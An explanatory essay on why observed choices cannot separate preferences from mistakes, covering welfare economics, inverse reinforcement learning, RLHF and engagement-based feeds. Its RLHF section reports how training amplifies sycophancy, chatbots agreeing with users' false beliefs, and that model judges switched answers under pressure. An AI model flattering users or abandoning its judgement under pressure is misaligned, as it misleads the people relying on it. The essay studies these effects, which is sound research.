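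Rayo and Becker's model predicts that people get used to a neighbour's wealth even if their own income never changes. Robson and Samuelson's model predicts that people trained to anticipate how they will adapt will seem more patient, because they will give less weight to immediate gains and losses that they know will soon fade. Neither paper tests its prediction.

An experiment could also help distinguish the evolutionary explanation from the one based on exploration. If people adapt because their feelings have limited range and precision, getting used to larger rewards should make them better at telling similar large rewards apart, and perhaps worse at telling small ones apart. The agents that Dubey and colleagues simulated can detect any difference in reward, however small, so their results give no reason to expect this.

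## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

If wanting and happiness are only loosely linked, a choice that leaves someone unhappy may be a mistake, or it may be what they wanted. Suppose an investor trades shares every week and loses money on the fees. They may enjoy trading, or they may wrongly believe they can beat the market. Either would lead to the same trades. A choice depends on both what a person wants and how well they pursue it, but an observer sees only the choice.

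### Any behaviour fits any view of what is good for someone

More data would not solve this problem. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, imagine that we could see every choice a person would ever make, and knew that the person never made a mistake. We still couldn't tell which situations were good for them, because people may care about what they could have chosen as well as what they get. Norma, who wanted someone else to divide the money, was one example. Kőszegi and Rabin use a more extreme one, in which a person's happiness is:

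- 3 if a painful death is the only option
- 2 if they can have either death or cake, and choose cake
- 1 if they can have either, and choose death

This person always chooses cake, but is happiest when death is unavoidable. Asking them to choose between "only death" and "death or cake" doesn't help, because they can still get cake. Choices show only how someone ranks the options within one situation, not whether that situation is better than another. Any pattern of behaviour is therefore consistent with any situation being the best one.

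Common sense rules out the cake example, but it doesn't settle every case. In experiments, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. They may not mind getting less than the stranger, or they may mind a great deal but feel worse about making the stranger poorer. In a 1989 survey by George Loewenstein and colleagues, people said they would be less satisfied with a settlement if the other side got more, even when their own share stayed the same.

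Choices also cannot prove that someone is making a mistake. Suppose a man always eats sweets when he has them in the house, never gets rid of them, and would be happier without them. He may underestimate the temptation each time, or he may understand it perfectly but find locking the sweets away so humiliating that he is better off eating them. Kőszegi and Rabin show that for any theory of mistakes, a theory without mistakes can imply the same behaviour and welfare.

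### What bets on a coin can reveal

Economists can still learn about mistakes if they assume something about preferences. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, a 2007 paper by the same two economists, describes a woman who bets on a fair coin.

| Previous flips | Bet she chooses | Bet she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120 for heads, $90 for tails | $85 for heads, $120 for tails |
| Three heads | $85 for heads, $120 for tails | $120 for heads, $90 for tails |

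If heads and tails are equally likely, the bet paying $120 or $90 is better than the one paying $120 or $85. Yet after three heads she chooses the worse bet. If she prefers more money to less and doesn't care how the coin lands, she must think tails is now more likely. After three tails, she makes the opposite error. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result, a different one is "due".

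Her mistake helps explain other choices. After three heads, she would rather have 4 apples for heads and 4 oranges for tails than 5 oranges for heads and 5 apples for tails. If she thinks tails is due, she is giving up a piece of fruit for what she believes is a better chance of getting oranges. We can then conclude that she prefers oranges, although her bet doesn't make her any more likely to get them. If we didn't know about her mistake, she would seem to want less fruit.

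We could instead suppose that she makes no mistake and enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin reject this explanation because it has to be invented after she bets, whereas the gambler's fallacy predicts how she will bet on other coins and for other prizes. Their argument is convincing, but they have to assume that her taste for money has nothing to do with coins. The argument doesn't depend on why she holds the false belief. Dorst argues in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* that even people who follow the rules of probability would commit the fallacy.

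### Planners and rewards

The same problem arises in a more general form for an AI system that tries to learn what someone wants by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using two parts:

- A reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it.
- A planner turns the reward function into behaviour. It includes all of the person's skills, biases and bad habits, and any rule counts as a planner, even one that always picks the worst action.

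Suppose Dana can have tea or coffee each morning and always has tea. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Pick the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Pick the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Pick tea, whatever the rewards |

An AI system that accepted the first explanation would bring Dana tea. One that accepted the second would replace her tea with coffee, and one that accepted the third would have no reason to do either.

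Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with everything a person does. This is true because we can always pair the reward function with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Watching the person for longer wouldn't help, since the theorem already assumes that we know what they would do in every situation.

The possible losses are large. If rewards range from −1 to 1, the system's worst error is to bring a drink worth −1 when the other is worth 1, a loss of 2. Always bringing tea risks that full loss, because Dana may hate tea. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss. An earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies more generally that, whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

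### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation of Dana's behaviour has to reproduce that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour.

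The three explanations in the table are hardly any longer than that. The rational one needs only the program for Dana's behaviour and an instruction to score 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. Applied to her whole life, it implies she has never made a mistake. A realistic explanation would have to include much more, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the realistic explanation to be longer, but they call this a conjecture because nobody has precisely defined a realistic explanation.

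Their other result doesn't depend on that conjecture. If we take a realistic explanation and reverse both parts, we get a Dana who wants the opposite of everything and consistently pursues the opposite of what she wants. Her behaviour is the same, and the program needs only a few extra instructions. The usual version of Occam's razor halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so the reversed explanation might be somewhat less likely. But if the conjecture is right, the explanations in the table are much shorter than either of these, and would therefore be much more probable.

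These results depend on the programming language. We could design a language in which the program for the realistic explanation is the single character "0" and all the others are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which basic steps, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, take little code. They admit that researchers have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable. Designing a language to favour the right explanation wouldn't help, because we would have to know the right explanation first.

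People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They also suggest that it may help to know how someone reached a decision. In their example, Alice has a very strong hand at poker, but Bob is playing confidently. Alice stays in. She may want to win Bob's money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the only hand that would beat hers. We could tell which if we saw her calculation, but we would first have to know what her brain activity represents.

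### Assuming where people go wrong

The simplest assumption about error is that people make only random slips, as in Boltzmann rationality, but this misleads an observer when someone keeps making the same mistake. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin turn the coin example into a method for finding repeated mistakes. They start with a choice in which nearly everyone wants the same thing, usually more money. They compare the beliefs it reveals with the facts, then use any errors to interpret other choices. For example, economists could offer the weekly trader bets on whether the shares they have just bought will do better than others. If the trader keeps making these bets and losing, they are probably trading because of a false belief, not just for fun.

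The method can show that someone has made a mistake, but not always which one. Suppose a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, and would choose that now, but asks for one during labour. She may have been unable to imagine the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her. Or she may have known how bad it would be but been unable to stick to her plan, in which case her earlier choice is. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour to separate the two explanations. For instance, if the first is right, women who have given birth before might predict their choices better.

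### Asking how happy people are

Researchers using happiness surveys can sometimes avoid having to decide who is making a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin recommend comparing similar groups of people who face different options, rather than people who face the same options and choose differently. If someone who picks an apple is happier than someone who picks an orange, it doesn't follow that the second person should have picked the apple. But when England raised its school-leaving age, everyone affected lost the option of leaving at 15. In 2007, Philip Oreopoulos found that teenagers who stayed an extra year only because of the law were happier many years later. Leaving at 15 might have been a mistake for them, although the survey could not show how unhappy they had been during the extra year. Like Levitt's coin tosses, this kind of comparison shows the average effect on a group, not whether any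 one person made a mistake.

Reports of happiness can't replace preferences altogether, because people want things besides happiness. A medical student who chooses a prestigious hospital over a more sociable one may be less happy there without having made a mistake. The reports also depend on context. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, note that when people rate their lives, they give extra weight to whatever has their attention then.

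### Counting only unambiguous choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare in terms of choices rather than hidden preferences. Under their rule, A is better for someone than B if they never choose B when A is available, however the options are presented. If they sometimes choose B, the rule may not rank the two.

The rule can't rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked tea above coffee, coffee above juice, and juice above tea. Whichever drink a person chose when all three were available, they would be rejecting the one ranked above it, so at least one of the rankings must be wrong. If someone chooses between pairs in this same circle but takes tea when offered all three, the rule ranks tea above coffee and coffee above juice, but doesn't rank juice and tea. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more pairs of options without sometimes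 overruling a person's choice.

The rule is least useful when choices depend on how the options are presented. Infante and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which students who had just received a free coffee mug typically valued it at $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. If the same person would give both answers, the rule ranks the mug above $3 and below $8, but can't compare it with $5. It also can't determine whether the student with the essay should follow the plan made in week 1 or the decision made in week 5.

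Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude some choices, such as those that people make while confused. But someone has to decide which choices to exclude, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone can't settle this. One analyst might ignore the student's week 5 decision because the student was tempted, and another might ignore the week 1 plan because the work was too far away to seem real. Their rule also counts any mistake that a person makes every time as a preference. Under this rule, tea is better for Dana because she always chooses it, so the rule avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem only by assuming that she isn't anti-rational.

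### Errors that save effort

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different assumption, called resource rationality, that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. This would explain many apparent errors. For example, acting out of habit saves the effort of planning, and someone who shares a false news story may not have thought it worth checking.

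Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest this assumption may work where simplicity fails. It makes the anti-rational Dana very unlikely, because she would have to put effort into working out what she wanted most and then avoid it. It also gives more weight to choices people have thought about longer, which seems reasonable when the stakes are high.

The weakness is that nobody can observe how much people dislike the effort of thinking either. Suppose someone doesn't look for a cheaper energy tariff, although they expect that two hours of searching would save them 60 euros. If they would pay 20 euros to avoid each hour of searching, they are making a mistake, because avoiding the whole search is worth only 40 euros to them. If they would pay 40 euros an hour, they are right not to search. An analyst who picks this figure after seeing the behaviour could make almost any error look sensible. Researchers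 can test the assumption when they can change the effort involved. If a website did the comparison for free and the person switched at once, effort would be a better explanation than not caring about the money.

Armstrong and Mindermann had doubts about a related idea, that biases were sensible in the conditions in which humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

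### Whether there are true preferences underneath

All attempts to correct for mistakes, except Bernheim and Rangel's, seem to assume that a person has correct preferences to recover. Infante and colleagues doubt this. They argue that behavioural economists picture people as an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. These economists study the shell in detail, but assume the agent is rational without explaining how it thinks.

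Owning a mug for a few minutes is hardly a good reason to value it twice as highly, so the two valuations seem inconsistent, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Nor can we tell from the experiment with hungry office workers whether they should have an apple or a chocolate bar next week. In the Allais problem, expected utility theory rules out choosing A and D together but allows either A and C or B and D, so it doesn't identify which choice was the mistake.

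Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two suppliers sell the same energy, nearly everyone would rather pay the lower price. The coin bets are similar, because more money is better and the odds are known. Both cases have a standard that doesn't depend on the person's own judgement, but there is no such standard for what a mug is worth to someone.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for corrected preferences without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's preferences fit together, not how the person formed them. This answers the psychological objection, but consistency alone doesn't show which of the two prices for the mug is correct, since a person could hold either one consistently.

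We could ask people which of their choices they stand by. When Nielsen and Rehbeck did this, many people kept the rules they had adopted and changed their choices, which suggests that some inconsistencies are mistakes by the person's own standards. But those standards can change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais problem, and that some changed their minds after reading an argument for one side.

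Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct preferences as needed from their reasons and values. Someone might like a mug's colour and already own too many mugs, but have no price in mind until an experimenter asks for one. Further questions could help them decide on a price, but they would have had no earlier price to report correctly or incorrectly.

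## How AI systems infer what people want from what they choose

Designers of AI systems that learn from people's choices have to assume some rule that links what a person wants to what the person does, even though people don't all agree on which choices are mistakes. The system uses this rule to infer a reward function from the choices. If the rule is false, the system's model is misspecified, and the reward function it infers may also be wrong.

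### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised in 2000, starts with behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. It usually has three steps:

1. The system records what a person did in each situation, such as which way a driver turned at each junction.
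2. It takes a candidate reward function and calculates how likely those actions would have been if the driver had wanted what the function rewards.
3. It adjusts the reward function until the recorded actions are as likely as possible.

The second step needs a rule for how people act on what they want. One of the most common is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an action a is:

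P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / (the sum of e^(βQ(b)) over every available action b)

Q(a), the value of action a, is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards the person can get afterwards. The rationality parameter β (unrelated to the β of present bias) sets how reliably the person picks better actions. When β is 0, they choose at random, and as it grows, they come closer to always choosing the best action.

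Suppose a driver has three routes home, with values of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The formula predicts that they take the routes 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A system that assumed the correct β could work out from these percentages that the values are 1 apart, but not the values themselves, because 12, 11 and 10 would give the same percentages. It has to assume β because values half as far apart with a β of 2 would fit equally well.

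A driver who never made a mistake would reveal less about their preferences. If they took the best route every day, the system would learn which route they liked most, but not how strongly they preferred it or how they ranked the other two.

### Learning from comparisons

People can't easily demonstrate the ideal answer to every question someone might ask a chatbot, but they can say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe its standard stages:

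1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. A reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
3. Further training changes the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores.

Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores, then:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

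Solving this for the gap between the scores gives (1/β) × ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often people pick A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating the model as a local approximation. Real labels also reflect people's tiredness, instructions, expertise and disagreements about values. The model's main attraction is that it is simple to fit.

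Suppose people pick answer A over answer B 80% of the time, and β is 1. The odds are 4 to 1, so the inferred gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. Now suppose the screen always showed A more prominently, and that people would otherwise have picked it only 60% of the time. The true gap is then ln 1.5, or about 0.41, so the reward model ranks the answers correctly but infers a gap more than three times too large. If the display had instead favoured B and lowered A's share from 60% to 40%, the inferred gap would be −0.41 and the reward model would wrongly score B higher.

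A display bias this large is plausible. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a classic experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position as a reason. From these choices, a Bradley–Terry model would infer a gap of nearly 1.39 between two identical products.

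### Why more data does not help

If A is chosen in 80% of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.9 to 1.9. With 10,000 comparisons, it narrows to about 1.34 to 1.44. The extra data makes the estimate of 1.39 more precise but no more accurate, since the true gap is 0.41.

Random slips are less harmful. If people pressed the wrong button in a tenth of comparisons, an 80% preference would look like 74%, and the inferred utility gap would shrink from 1.39 to 1.05. Such slips make every preference look weaker, but they can't reverse one unless they affect more than half of the answers.

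Developers can remove some biases by changing how they collect the data. For example, if 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but showing A on the favoured side of the screen raises its share by 20 percentage points and showing it on the other side lowers its share by 20, developers can show A on each side half the time. People will then pick A 80% of the time on one side and 40% on the other, which averages to the correct 60%. This doesn't work for biases toward features of the answer itself, such as flattery or length, because those features are the same on either side.

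Pooling different people's choices can also mislead the system even when nobody is making a mistake. Suppose 60% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. A wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it first, even though its average value is 0.6 and B's is 4. According to *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that whenever choices depend on something the system can't see, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs ranks options by how often they win on average, not by their expected utility.

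The last stage of RLHF can then magnify an error in the scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual objective, which rewards high scores but penalises the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. The optimal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(kr), where r is the answer's score and k is how strongly training favours high scores. If the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often, and k is 3, the correct score gap of 0.41 makes it give A 77% of the time. The inflated gap of 1.39 raises this to 98%, and the reversed gap lowers it to 23%.

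Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's false beliefs. Light training makes a chatbot more sycophantic if answers that agree with the user score higher on average than answers that correct them. Heavier training gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough to increase sycophancy. The effect almost disappears if the original chatbot nearly always gives the same kind of answer, because training then has few alternatives to reinforce. In their experiments, agreement often scored higher, and this changed the chatbots' behaviour in every set-up tested.

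### How far a wrong model of people can mislead

These examples show that a false assumption can cause errors, but they don't show whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging and one encouraging result.

The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. However closely the model is required to match a person's real behaviour, some possible person meets that requirement and still leads the system to infer a reward function that is very far from the right one. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who picks a number between 0 and 1. If the person picks 0.9, the system infers that they want high numbers. But they might become a billion times more likely to pick from a tiny sliver around 0.9 only when they want a number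 very close to 0. If the sliver is narrow enough, their overall behaviour hardly differs from what the model predicts, even though picking 0.9 is strong evidence that they want a low number.

Nobody behaves like this, and Hong and colleagues had to place the oddity exactly where the system would be looking. Their encouraging result excludes such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for one option rises, an action that has started to become less likely never becomes more likely again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate better can't make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition:

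average squared error in the reward function ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The second error is a standard measure of how much the predicted probabilities of actions differ from the real ones, and c is larger when different reward functions lead to more sharply different behaviour. Halving the model's error halves the maximum error in the reward function, though the actual error may not fall.

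Hong and colleagues then tested simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, who cared too little about the future, or who were still learning. They also recorded ten real people playing a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, and the system had to infer where the pad was. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a system that assumed they were skilled pilots could infer the wrong position. The system's estimate improved steadily as the researchers made the model of the players more realistic. However, the pad's position was a single number, and what people want from an assistant is much harder to describe.

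Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that, with unlimited data, a system using the Boltzmann model will correctly learn which behaviour is best as long as the person's best action in each situation is also their most likely one. That is why turning 60% into 80% did less damage than turning it into 40%. To correctly rank all possible ways of behaving, including risky ones, the system must also learn how much better one action is than another. That ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the model's sole mistake is the value of β.

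Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measured the size of the errors. For a wide class of models, including Boltzmann rationality, arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. For example, someone who picks A 50.1% of the time behaves almost identically to someone who picks it 49.9% of the time, but their inferred preferences are opposite. Confusing the two hardly matters if both people are nearly indifferent, but it matters more if they have strong preferences and choose haphazardly for some other reason.

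A slightly wrong discount rate can also cause large errors. Suppose a person values a reward one step later at 0.90 of its immediate value, but the system assumes 0.91. Now take a reward of 910 points for entering an office and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At the system's rate these cancel, since 0.91 × 1,000 is 910, so the system could add both to any reward function that fits the person's behaviour without worsening the fit. But at the person's real rate the penalty counts as only 900, so each visit would gain 10 points. If the person's real preferences involve differences of 1 or 2 points, that gain would outweigh all of them, even when the person has no reason to visit the office.

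### How the results fit together

The two teams' conclusions don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. Hong and colleagues assumed that only one reward function fits the data best, and bounded the average error for people whose behaviour meets their condition. Skalse and Abate asked for a guarantee that covers every reward function that fits, including the strange one with the office. A system that favoured simple reward functions would probably never choose that one. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true one.

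Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues measured error by the squared distance between the numbers in the two reward functions. If one function gives A and B scores of 0.01 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 0.01, the distance is tiny but the preferences are opposite. Multiplying every score by 100 creates a large distance without changing any preference. This objection weakens the encouraging result more than the discouraging one, because a small distance does not show that acting on the inferred reward function is safe. Skalse and Abate add that nobody has established whether people's behaviour usually satisfies log-concavity, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

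A better model of people should usually help an AI system infer what they want, but no known theorem guarantees that a nearly correct model is safe. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan. In their experiments, wrong models of people could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and these errors shrank as the models improved. When the system's model included the right kind of irrationality, the system could even learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one.

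### People who are still learning

Most of this theory assumes that people follow a fixed rule, but people often find out what they like by trying things. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who samples several genres of film before finding that they like thrillers most. A system that treated their early choices as settled preferences would keep recommending films they had already decided against.

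The researchers proved what a system could infer from watching two kinds of learner. The first, a no-regret learner, makes choices that become as good on average as always choosing the best option. The system can find this person's favourite by guessing that it is whatever they chose last. Its total loss from wrong guesses will be at most slightly larger than the person's loss while learning. But the system may never learn how much the person likes the other options. Someone who watches only thrillers could like every genre equally or dislike all the others, and the system could not tell which, however long it watched them.

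The second kind of learner chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, using their current estimate of how good each option is, and that estimate gradually becomes accurate. Because they still occasionally choose worse options, the system can infer how much better one option is than another from how often they choose each. If the person's average error falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of choices, the system's average error falls at nearly the same rate, so observing four times as many choices would about halve it.

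This guarantee requires the system to know β, and it weakens if the person rarely chooses some of the options. The paper contains no experiments and leaves two further guarantees as conjectures. It also points out that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every option, which isn't realistic for people with limited time and attention.

### What real human feedback looks like

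In RLHF, the people giving feedback are often paid annotators judging answers to questions they didn't ask. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing collections of ratings from 0 to 100, PRISM, in which people rated chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which they rated how harmful prompts were. They compared scores that the same person had given to identical or very similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

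Some contradictions were about things nobody would have a strong view on. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Other contradictions seemed to depend on which consideration came to mind. One person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive. In the most alarming case, a person rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0.

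In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. This suggests that contradictions aren't only random noise, which would mostly average out over enough people. The limited scale might explain part of the difference, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 will look very consistent. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, though this doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model. They think people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

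Wu tested how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This suggests that many of the original choices were too weak to remember, but not that they were wrong, since Wu made the swaps afterwards.

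In another experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing 16% of them halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a small model, while a larger model took 33%. The usual measure of a reward model, how often it ranks pairs correctly, showed little of the early damage, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls nearly destroyed the model's ability to tell good answers from bad, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Close calls are also where people seem most likely to be swayed by how the answers are displayed or worded.

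Using language models as judges may replace one bias with another. Wu asked models to choose between answers and then pressed them to change their choices. The typical model switched 91% of the time, although newer models may switch less often.

### Giving less weight to doubtful choices

Developers who suspect that some choices are biased could ignore them or give them less weight. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, gave them less weight by using a different β for each comparison. A language model first estimated the probability that a person's choice reflected a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The researchers then set β close to 0 for choices that were probably biased and close to 1 for the rest.

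Suppose four people compare a right answer with a wrong one, and three pick the wrong one. With β fixed at 1, the inferred reward gap (right minus wrong) is ln(1/3), or −1.10, so the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. If β is 0.1 for the three biased choices and 1 for the correct one, the best-fitting gap is about 1.64 in favour of the right answer. Lowering β would not have reversed the ranking if all four people had picked the wrong answer, because no choice would have favoured the right one.

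Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. They made up the human feedback so that the biased answer won a fixed share of the comparisons, then used it to train a reward model and then a chatbot. Before this training, the chatbot gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. The table shows how often it did after training.

| Biased choices for each unbiased one | Fixed β of 1 | Varying β |
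|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, the chatbot learned to copy whichever answer usually won. Varying β at random did no better, so the improvement came from identifying the biased choices. The size of the improvement also depended on how well the judging model could identify them. The chatbot's answers improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judging model detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time.

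Real feedback would be harder to correct. Each test question had a known unbiased answer, and Horter and colleagues used some of these answers to decide how sharply to lower β and to correct the judging model's systematic errors. They had no such answer for a question like whether a neutral reply about Kanye West is balanced or evasive. Behaviour alone can't show which ratings are mistakes, so adjusting β for such questions would mean letting a language model decide which of a person's conflicting ratings to believe. The researchers acknowledge that this risks paternalism.

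## What AI designers can use besides a single utility function

The software that orders a social media feed has far more behaviour to learn from than any collection of ratings provides. It predicts which posts each person will click on, reply to or linger over, and puts those near the top, which researchers call engagement-based ranking. This method treats a click as a revealed preference, so it can go wrong when people click on things they would rather not have seen.

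### When more engagement means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform could make its users worse off even if its owners cared only about those users' welfare, and not about the advertising they can sell by taking up more of people's time. They compare such a platform to a party host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because a guest keeps emptying it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves crisps or hopes someone will take the bowl away.

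In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and watches videos one after another.

- v is the average value of a video to the considered side, which wants another one with probability q each time. Once it has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to it.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one video takes.
- p is the probability that the impulsive side carries on to the next video automatically, even if the considered side has had enough.

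The considered side also decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if it expects the visit to be worthwhile. For people who open it:

average videos per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos the user wants to watch and the second covers the extra ones. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. The table shows two ways to make visits longer.

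| Videos | p | q | Videos per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |

A platform that records only the length of visits can't distinguish the second row from the third. If it keeps making the videos harder to stop watching, visits reach 15 videos when p is about 0.83, and by then they are worth nothing to the user. Beyond that point the user stops opening the app, so recorded engagement would rise steadily and then fall to zero, much as some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

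Compulsive videos are not always bad for people, because the features that make them compulsive may also make them more enjoyable. Suppose v rises by 0.04 whenever p rises by 0.1. The benefit then grows from 5 to 6 as visits lengthen from 10 videos to 11, but falls to zero as they lengthen to nearly 19. Engagement therefore rises with benefit only at first, and the length of visits doesn't show when the benefit starts to fall.

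In the model, only the considered side's preferences count as the user's own. Behaviour can't confirm that assumption, just as it can't show whether the student's real preference was the plan made in week 1. But the model can still help designers choose which other data to collect. If the considered side decides whether to open the app, how often people come back is a better measure of the benefit than how long they stay, though people may also open apps out of habit. Arpit Agarwal and colleagues designed a recommender system around this idea in 2024.

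### What users say they want to see

Designers can also ask people what they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

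Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. Yet Milli and colleagues found that users rated its tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the writer's political opponents. They made readers feel angrier, but also slightly happier.

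The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents were about as common in both feeds. There were only about 20 tweets to choose from, so few civil tweets from opponents may have been available. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without any increase in tweets from the user's own side.

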